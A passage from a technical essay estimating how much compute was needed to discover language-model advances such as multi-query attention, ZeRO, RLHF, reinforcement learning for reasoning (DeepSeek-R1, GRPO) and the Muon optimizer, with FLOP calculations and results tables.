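The memory saving is just as easy to calculate. Shazeer's translation model had six layers that generate text, each with eight heads and 128 numbers per key or value. Each generated token adds 2 × 6 × 8 × 128 = 12,288 numbers to the cache, or 25 kilobytes at two bytes each. Sharing keys and values across the heads reduces this to 3 kilobytes. For his test batch of 1,024 sentences of 128 tokens, the cache for the generated text would shrink from 3.2 gigabytes to 0.4. The same calculation works for models that nobody has trained. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers and 96 heads of the same size would need 9.7 gigabytes for a single text of 2,048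 tokens, or 0.1 gigabytes with shared keys and values.

In Shazeer's test, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The eightfold cut in the cache can't fully explain this twelvefold speed-up, so other features of the implementation must have contributed.

Multi-query attention, unlike FlashAttention, changes what the network computes, so Shazeer had to train models to find out how much quality they would lose. He widened other layers to keep the total at 211 million parameters, and the logarithm of perplexity rose only from 1.424 to 1.439. Shrinking the cache by using fewer or smaller heads instead raised it to 1.480 or more. Each model trained for about two hours on a 32-core cluster of Google's TPU chips. That is roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or three hours on one H100.

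Sanderson and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent. They measured a training gain of 0.67x in their smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one, so it did slight harm in both. The 0.93x figure is hard to reconcile with their results, which list a lower minimum loss for the larger multi-query model (3.535) than for the baseline (3.542). By their definition, a model that beats the baseline's loss in the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1x. Their training measure also does not capture faster generation, which was the purpose of the method. They acknowledge this benefit and give its greater importance for large models and long texts as a reason for the label. As with the transformer, the label does not mean that anyone needed a large model to discover the method.

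Larger experiments helped check the loss of quality. Grouped-query attention, a compromise from 2023 that Meta used in Llama 3, shares each set of keys and values among several heads instead of all of them. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute of one of Shazeer's runs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that sharing keys and values also reduces the data that FlashAttention has to move, so the two savings add to each other.

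### Few operations, many chips

Some methods can be tested with very little computation, but only on multiple chips. In the simplest form of multi-chip training, every chip holds a full copy of the parameters and optimizer state. ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2019, divides these among the chips, and each chip fetches what it needs from the others. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 160 gigabytes, too much for any chip of the time. Split across 64 chips, it takes up 2.5 gigabytes on each.

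ZeRO's memory saving can be calculated by simple division, but the chips have to exchange more data. As with large MoE models, researchers can measure how much this slows training only on a real cluster. Barnett therefore records two quantities for each advance: the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. For ZeRO, he lists the operations as negligible and the hardware speed as 50,000 trillion operations per second, equal to 50 H100s or about 400 of the V100 chips common in 2019. FlashAttention's experiments used far more operations, but on hardware with a twentieth of that speed.

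Running ZeRO's hardware for ten minutes at 40 per cent of full speed would use about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in a little over eight hours, but it could not run the test. A limit on total operations would therefore barely have affected ZeRO's development, while a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out the tests its inventors ran. FlashAttention's inventors could have worked within the eight-chip limit, since their eight A100s were equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

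## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may not do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model further on people's judgements of its answers. It is part of post-training, the stage after pretraining, and it turned models like GPT-3 into assistants. Its benefit depends on what people think of the answers, so researchers cannot calculate it from a chip's specifications, as they can for FlashAttention.

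### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version behind InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model generates several answers to each of many more prompts, and people rank them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with the rankings.
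4. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model converts a difference in scores into a prediction about people:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

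A reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble those it learned from. A language model that pursues the score without restraint can drift towards strange answers that score well and please nobody. Step 4 therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become a million times as likely loses 0.28 points. Results were poor with no penalty and with β at 2.

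### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method began outside language modeling, when Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared short video clips of the agents' behavior. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The networks were tiny compared with language models.

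Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 2019. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue stories in a chosen style. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, and the model mostly learned to copy suitable sentences from the original text. The training changed the model's behaviour in the direction people wanted, but it did not turn GPT-2 into a useful assistant, which is consistent with Epoch AI's doubts about training so small a model this way.

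In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. By then, anyone who could train a 1.3-billion-parameter model could have seen that human feedback improved summaries more than a large increase in size did.

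InstructGPT extended this to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, ignoring ties. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

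Ouyang and colleagues report compute only for the largest model. The figures for the small model are estimates based on its size and the training settings, assuming it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was.

| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | none |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 | about 5 × 10^19 |

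Reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent as much compute as pretraining for the largest model. The smallest model's reinforcement learning required about as much computation as one H100 can do in a day and a half, although the networks involved would not fit in one chip's memory.

OpenAI trained every InstructGPT, including the one with 1.3 billion parameters, against a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Pretraining a network of that size on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five times as much as pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Most of the prompts for the rankings came from customers who were already using earlier versions of InstructGPT. A small laboratory could have copied the training procedure, but it would have had to find its own supply of realistic prompts.

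### What the training costs small and large models

RLHF can damage abilities that raters were not asked to judge, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The best-known evidence that this tax depends on scale comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion.

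RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at these tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. Among models specialised in programming, small ones also got worse and large ones improved. Bai and colleagues suggested that researchers who studied only models far smaller than the best of the day might have drawn the wrong conclusion. A team whose largest model had 3 billion parameters would have seen only the decline. Training a model of that size on as much text as GPT-3 takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Training one with 13 billion parameters on the same amount takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or nearly two years on one H100.

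This experiment did not isolate the effect of model size, though. Almost all the comparisons were between answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from judgements of text unlike what they would write. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the result. They also showed the models the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. This can make the improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

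Ouyang and colleagues had found a different pattern in the InstructGPT models. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to the GPT-3 model of the same size when the prompt included worked examples. HellaSwag tests common sense, SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the last row tests French–English translation. In the second version, the model continued to train on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

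| Test | RL alone: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining text: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the largest model lost the most on all four tests. Differences between the tests cannot fully explain the conflict with Bai's result, because both teams used HellaSwag and Bai's large models improved on it. Differences in training must also matter. For example, Bai and colleagues skipped the stage of imitating human answers and used much larger reward models. Ouyang and colleagues were also able to try only two learning rates on the 175-billion-parameter model, so poor tuning may account for some of its losses.

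Ouyang and colleagues used the 1.3-billion-parameter model to work out how heavily to weight the pretraining text. A coefficient of 20 or more reversed that model's losses in reading comprehension, but raising the drift penalty a hundredfold did not. They then used a coefficient of 27.8 at all three sizes, and it removed most of the damage even in the model that was more than 100 times as large. A team limited to 1.3 billion parameters could therefore have discovered both the tax and a way to avoid most of it, but not that some large models do not incur the tax even without a remedy.

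### The method and the assistant

The history above supports different answers about scale for the training method and for the product. The method worked on every size of language model that researchers tried from GPT-2 upwards, including models in Bai's experiment more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model that supplied the data. The product, a general assistant, also has to know things, follow complicated requests and write well, and a few hundred thousand comparisons cannot teach it all of that.

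Rejection sampling, a simpler way to use a reward model, makes the limit clear. The language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. Bai and colleagues usually had it choose from 16. If the language model writes a good answer one time in ten, a set of 16 will contain at least one 81 per cent of the time. If it writes a good answer one time in a thousand, the figure is 1.6 per cent, and neither the reward model nor a human rater will usually have anything good to choose. Bai and colleagues suggest that much of RLHF has a similar effect, making the better answers in the model's existing range more common.

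*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives an example of an ability that small models lacked. The task was to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct revisions and the approximate model sizes.

| | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
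| InstructGPT | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

Accuracy rose greatly with model size, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 at the two larger sizes. A researcher who stopped at 1.3 billion parameters would have seen almost no sign that models could do the task. On such a task, experiments at increasing model sizes have to reach several billion parameters before they show a trend.

Written feedback is a different method, however, and the components of RLHF itself scale more smoothly. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that learning from ranked preferences performed much better than imitation and often improved faster with model size. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how accurately a reward model with P parameters, trained on D comparisons, predicts which answer people find more helpful:

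accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Ten times as many comparisons therefore help about twice as much as ten times as many parameters. If the logarithms are natural, going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters adds only about six percentage points of accuracy. The formula has no threshold, so small runs would reveal its slope. But accuracy at comparing summaries changed fairly sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, possibly because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

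Small runs might also predict how much a larger model will improve. Bai and colleagues measured a model's drift during training by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π / π₀) over the model's answers. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence. They argue that this happens because a small change in the model's behaviour alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the divergence in proportion to its square. When models of different sizes were trained against the same reward model, plotting reward against this square root gave roughly parallel lines. If this holds generally, researchers can predict a large model's score by measuring how much a small model's score rises for a given drift and adding that rise to the large model's starting score.

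Bai and colleagues present this only as a conjecture, and their small models were the hardest to train stably. The conjecture also predicts the reward model's score, which did not match how much people's preferences changed. A team without large models would also have had to use small reward models, and when each model trained against a reward model of its own size, the small ones eventually scored poorly according to the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

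These limits matter less to researchers today, who can download pretrained models far more capable than GPT-3. They can run the feedback stage with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, but only because someone else has already done the pretraining.

### Why loss cannot measure the gain

Minimizing pretraining loss teaches a model to predict ordinary text, including text in which a request for a story is followed by more requests. Learning to answer the request instead moves the model away from that goal. When Ouyang and colleagues halved the pretraining text in the training mixture, the model's loss on that text often rose during reinforcement learning. Measured by pretraining loss, RLHF would usually have a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1x.

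The main alternative test is human preference. Ouyang and colleagues state that their training made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would. GPT-3 used about 130 times as much training compute as the small InstructGPT, or 24 times as much if the small model's total includes pretraining the reward model. Both ratios are lower bounds on the gain by this test, because people preferred the small model to GPT-3 rather than rating them equal.

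The size of the gain also depends on how well GPT-3 is prompted. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On the reward model's scale, these are leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the prompt removed about half of the advantage without any training.

On other tests, the same training appears to have made the model worse. The largest InstructGPT model scored 36.8 on French–English translation, even with pretraining text mixed into its training data. GPT-3 scored 35.5 with 6 billion parameters and 39.9 with 175 billion. By interpolation, a GPT-3 model with about 16 billion parameters would have matched InstructGPT, so the compute-equivalent gain was roughly 0.1x. The gain from one training method can therefore be more than 100x or less than 1x, depending on what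 the model is used for.

Josephson left RLHF out of his estimates. He expects its compute needs to differ from pretraining's because post-training research often uses smaller models but many experiments. Forethought's 2026 article says the gains from important post-training methods are rather likely to grow strongly with scale, though it acknowledges that nobody has measured a clean relation between compute and the gain in overall performance.

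The InstructGPT results are weak evidence that the gains from human feedback grow with model size. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that automated graders judged both true and informative rose from 19 to 29 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters, from 19 to 46 per cent at 6 billion, and from 25 to 69 per cent at 175 billion. But when the prompt also told the models to be careful and to admit uncertainty, the gains were 2, 13 and 7 points, which do not rise steadily with size.

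## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so it can do little computation on a hard problem if it must answer immediately. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps first and can use each one in the next. Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) got models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 18 to 57 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did no better or got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

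Reinforcement learning can train a model to write better chains of thought. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without explaining the training method. DeepSeek published a working method four months later. The method strengthens correct solutions that the model already finds sometimes, so it may have been useless until pretrained models were good enough.

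### Rewarding correct answers

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or programming tasks with tests. It therefore needs neither the human raters nor the reward model of RLHF. DeepSeek's version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
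2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and one is correct. The correct attempt gets an A of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the values are 1 and −1. If none or all of them are correct, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

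### How often the model must already succeed

As with rejection sampling, the model needs at least one good answer among its attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. Dividing 16 by this chance gives the average number of attempts needed for each problem the model solves at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success | Attempts per such problem |
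|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 20% | 97% | 16 |

A low success rate at first only increases the number of attempts needed. If a large model succeeds 20 per cent of the time and a model a tenth of its size succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the small model needs 6.5 times as many attempts. Each attempt takes a tenth of the compute, so the small model still finds useful problems with less compute. If its success rate is 0.01 per cent, it needs about 600 times as many attempts as the large model and 60 times as much compute. The experiment becomes impractical at some point, although the formula has no sharp threshold.

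The average success rate can also mislead. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that the model solves every problem once in a hundred attempts, or that it solves 5 per cent of the problems once in five attempts and never solves the rest. In the second case, a researcher can find the solvable problems and train on them alone. *CoScale-RL* (2026) uses a version of this strategy, in which it labels problems as solvable or unsolvable, collects more written solutions to the unsolvable ones for the model to imitate, and applies reinforcement learning only to problems the model can already solve. How large a model must be to be useful therefore depends on the problems, and a small laboratory can use a smaller model if it chooses easier ones.

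### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, using only reinforcement learning. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. At the initial success rate, the formula above gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so a lack of correct answers was never much of a problem on questions of this difficulty.

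The model's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. The released model, R1, went through further stages that made its reasoning easier to read and improved its answers to ordinary requests.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, or more than 11 years on one chip. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 per cent of V3's pretraining compute.

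DeepSeek's researchers first tried a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and Guo and colleagues advise others to use sufficiently large models when testing the method. The researchers also ran a pilot with about 30 billion parameters before committing to the largest model. A team that had only the two smallest models and judged the method by AIME would probably have given up on it.

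However, AIME is hard for a small model. The same researchers used a 16-billion-parameter model to compare GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, on MATH, an easier set of problems. PPO did much worse with its usual settings, but changing one of them brought it close to GRPO. A small model was therefore good enough for comparing algorithms on problems that were not too hard for it.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation

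DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach R1's level by reinforcement learning alone. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B this way for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy by distillation, in which the model imitated 800,000 examples produced largely with DeepSeek's own models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

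| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained this way need enormous compute and may still fall short of distilled ones. But Qwen2.5-32B is small only in total parameters. It uses all 32 billion on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would put pretraining at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's. The two reinforcement learning runs also had similar numbers of steps and attempts. The large difference in their results is good evidence that the base model matters, but weak evidence that compute is the reason.

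Distillation also worked on much smaller models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the usual approximation, this distillation took about 10^20 FLOP, or three days on one H100. Small networks can evidently learn to use long chains of thought, even though the ones in Wei's experiments, which had no such training, could not. But distillation needs a stronger model to supply the examples, so it doesn't show that a small laboratory could have discovered long chains of thought.

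### Small models that learned without a teacher

Another DeepSeek experiment is better evidence on that point. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, for about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It chose this model because it predated o1 and so could not have learned from the published output of reasoning models. After training, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent.

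DeepSeek, by contrast, failed with another 7-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had seen far less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen2-Math. If so, parameter count is a poor measure of whether a model is ready for this training.

TinyZero, a Berkeley project, reproduced part of DeepSeek's result in January 2025 on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its 0.5-billion-parameter model only guessed, but models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to try combinations and check them. The developers put the cost at under $30. The game is much narrower than competition mathematics, but it gives a model many chances to succeed and takes little compute.

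Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, and according to Khatri and colleagues, the model rivalled larger ones on some tests. But ProRL started with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so its success is weak evidence of what a small model could have learned before R1 existed.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) systematically studies how the base model affects the results of reinforcement learning, using 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP for the reinforcement learning. Base models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after reinforcement learning, and the pattern became clearer as its compute increased. Pretraining loss predicted the models' scores before reinforcement learning less reliably. A researcher who chose a base model by its initial score could therefore overlook one that would learn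 more.

### How much the base model already knew

Part of the gain may have come from pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI models. They say this text helped the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the base version of V3 wrote self-correcting passages before any reinforcement learning. They also found that GRPO's formula favoured longer answers among the wrong ones, so longer answers did not necessarily reflect better reasoning.

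*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on a standard set of MATH problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of the Qwen model's gain must have come from bringing out habits it had learned in pretraining. A small experiment on one family of models could therefore have made a useless reward look effective.

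The choice of baseline also affects the apparent gain. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero scored 62 points higher than its base model but 39 points higher than DeepSeek's ordinary assistant, which was built on the same base and scored 39.2 per cent. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested many smaller models and found that reinforcement learning often brought only modest improvements when the comparisons were fair. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a score by more than three points.

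These criticisms apply more to the small replications than to R1, which solved about 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, which were published after it was trained. They also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, which makes a capable base model seem more important. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds a mathematical model on a similar idea. In the stage it analyses, the accuracy of each way of solving a problem stays fixed, and further training only makes the language model choose the valid ways more often.

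### Predicting long runs from short ones

Researchers who have a suitable base model must still choose among many versions of the training method. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta testing whether short runs could guide this choice. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems a model solved, R, as a function of the compute used for reinforcement learning, C, and fitted the curve

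R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which performance has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Unlike the power laws used for pretraining loss, this curve levels off below 100 per cent.

A difference in ceilings can reverse the ranking of two methods. In an invented example, both methods start at 20 per cent and have a B of 1. Method P has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Method Q has a ceiling of 65 per cent and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

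| GPU-hours | P | Q | GPU-hours P needs to match Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 31.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 48.1% | 15,000 |
| 6,000 | 45.7% | 50.0% | impossible |

The compute-equivalent gain of Q over P rises from 0.6x to 3x and then becomes undefined. Epoch AI cites the curves that Khatri and colleagues measured as an example of software progress that depends on scale.

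This reversal happened with two choices. Small batches of problems did better early on, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but later gave better results. A researcher who compared only the scores at the end of short runs would have chosen wrongly both times, although the fitted curves correctly predicted that longer answers would eventually do better.

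The importance of other choices depended on the rest of the method. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the researchers' basic method. Removing this change from the finished method, called ScaleRL, barely reduced the performance of the 8-billion-parameter model, although a larger mixture-of-experts model still benefited from it. Similarly, replacing DAPO, a common formula for the training update, with one called CISPO raised the ceiling considerably in the early tests. In the finished method, the two had similar ceilings, but CISPO was more efficient. Different ways of normalising the rewards made little difference in either test. The large early gains partly reflected weaknesses in the basic method, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

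The forecasts for ScaleRL were accurate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. But this forecast, like most of the others, extended a run to only twice its length. The forecasts did not use runs on one size of model to predict the performance of another, which pretraining ladders do. Model size clearly mattered, since the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

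The short runs also took a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because performance had not yet settled into the curve. Each GPU in the Nvidia GB200s they used does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the excluded part alone would take one H100 about five months.

Three papers from 2026 give further reasons for caution about extrapolating from small runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that nobody can reliably estimate the performance ceiling from a run that stops well before reaching it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* shows that a curve that levels off and a logarithmic line that keeps rising can both closely fit the same limited range of compute, so a good fit to a short run doesn't settle which method will win a much longer one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement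 Learning Scaling Laws* compares small experiments with large ones to test predictions of the best settings, the best model and data sizes, and final performance. It argues that no scaling law will hold for every reinforcement learning task. If so, a developer would have to establish a new law for each kind of task instead of reusing one from mathematics tasks.

### What reasoning training was worth

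Ho and Berg (2025), whose estimate appears in Epoch AI's overview, estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly 10x increase in training compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. They plotted the performance of published models against compute, so the estimate also reflects any other differences between those models. Developers have released little information about post-training compute. These tests measure the kind of reasoning that the training improves, so the gain on translation or conversation could be far smaller.

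Measures of training gains also leave out the compute needed to write long answers. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8 per cent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with 711 tokens. But extra tokens alone don't explain R1's lead. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 did and barely improved GPT-4o's score.

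A single figure of 10x isn't enough to tell whether the gain grows with scale. Forethought expects that it does, as with other post-training methods, because small models have too few successes to learn from and stop improving at a lower level of performance. It calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, and thinks a clean experiment would be difficult because the main benefit of this training may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The result also depends on every earlier stage of training, so a fair comparison across scales would have to control for the choice of text and the whole pretraining process.

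### Could researchers have found it earlier?

In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR*, an early and simpler version of reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model wrote out reasoning for each problem, then trained on the attempts that reached the correct answer. When it failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, pretrained with about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. It scored 10.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 5.8 per cent for a version trained to give answers directly.

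Zelikman and colleagues also reported that GPT-2 could not begin this process even on simple arithmetic, which supports Epoch AI's suspicion that reasoning training would not have helped it. By 2021, however, anyone could download a model good enough to show some effect.

The effect was small, and it could not have grown much with the models of the time. GPT-J could handle only 2,048 tokens, so it could not have written the long passages of trial and correction that appeared in R1-Zero's answers, which could be 32 times that length. It had also been trained on much less mathematics than later models. Researchers had other promising ideas too, such as rewarding each step of a solution or searching through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek tried both before R1 and could not make either work well at scale.

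The evidence became clearer in February 2024, when DeepSeek introduced GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and raised its MATH score from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. This was seven months before o1, but the five-point gain was little indication of how well R1-Zero would perform. Later that year, reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on Qwen2-Math-7B's AIME score.

Compute alone doesn't explain why this took until 2024. Alibaba reported training Qwen2-7B, the base for the mathematics model, on about 7 trillion tokens. This would take roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3 took in 2020. The reinforcement learning could have needed much less compute. With 512 attempts per step and 2,000 tokens per attempt, 10,000 steps on a model of this size would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed could do that much arithmetic in 18 days,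 although generating text is usually slower.

A laboratory with GPT-3's budget could therefore have paid for both stages in 2020. To build a suitable base model, it would have had to collect trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics, and train a model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3 for far longer than Kaplan's rule recommended. The model would also have needed to handle much longer texts. A small laboratory could not have paid for that pretraining. Until someone released such a model, it could have tested reinforcement learning only on weaker ones like GPT-J.

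## Optimizers and data selection

Most proposed improvements to language models are much less ambitious than the transformer or reinforcement learning for reasoning. A researcher changes the rule that updates the weights, replaces one component of a layer or filters the training text more strictly, then trains a few models with under a billion parameters to see whether the change helps. Other researchers have repeated many of these tests with larger models, which provides some evidence of how often the results of small experiments hold at larger sizes.

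### Muon and the NanoGPT speedrun

An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss, to update the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for years, is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It updates each weight separately, dividing the average of that weight's recent gradients by their typical size. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Muon* to treat each weight matrix as a whole instead.

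Muon adds up recent gradients in a matrix, M. A singular value decomposition splits M into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain a set of independent directions and Σ contains the strength of M along each one. Muon keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal:

M_t = μ × M_(t−1) + gradient

W_t = W_(t−1) − η × UVᵀ

Here W is the weight matrix, μ sets how long old gradients count, and η is the learning rate.

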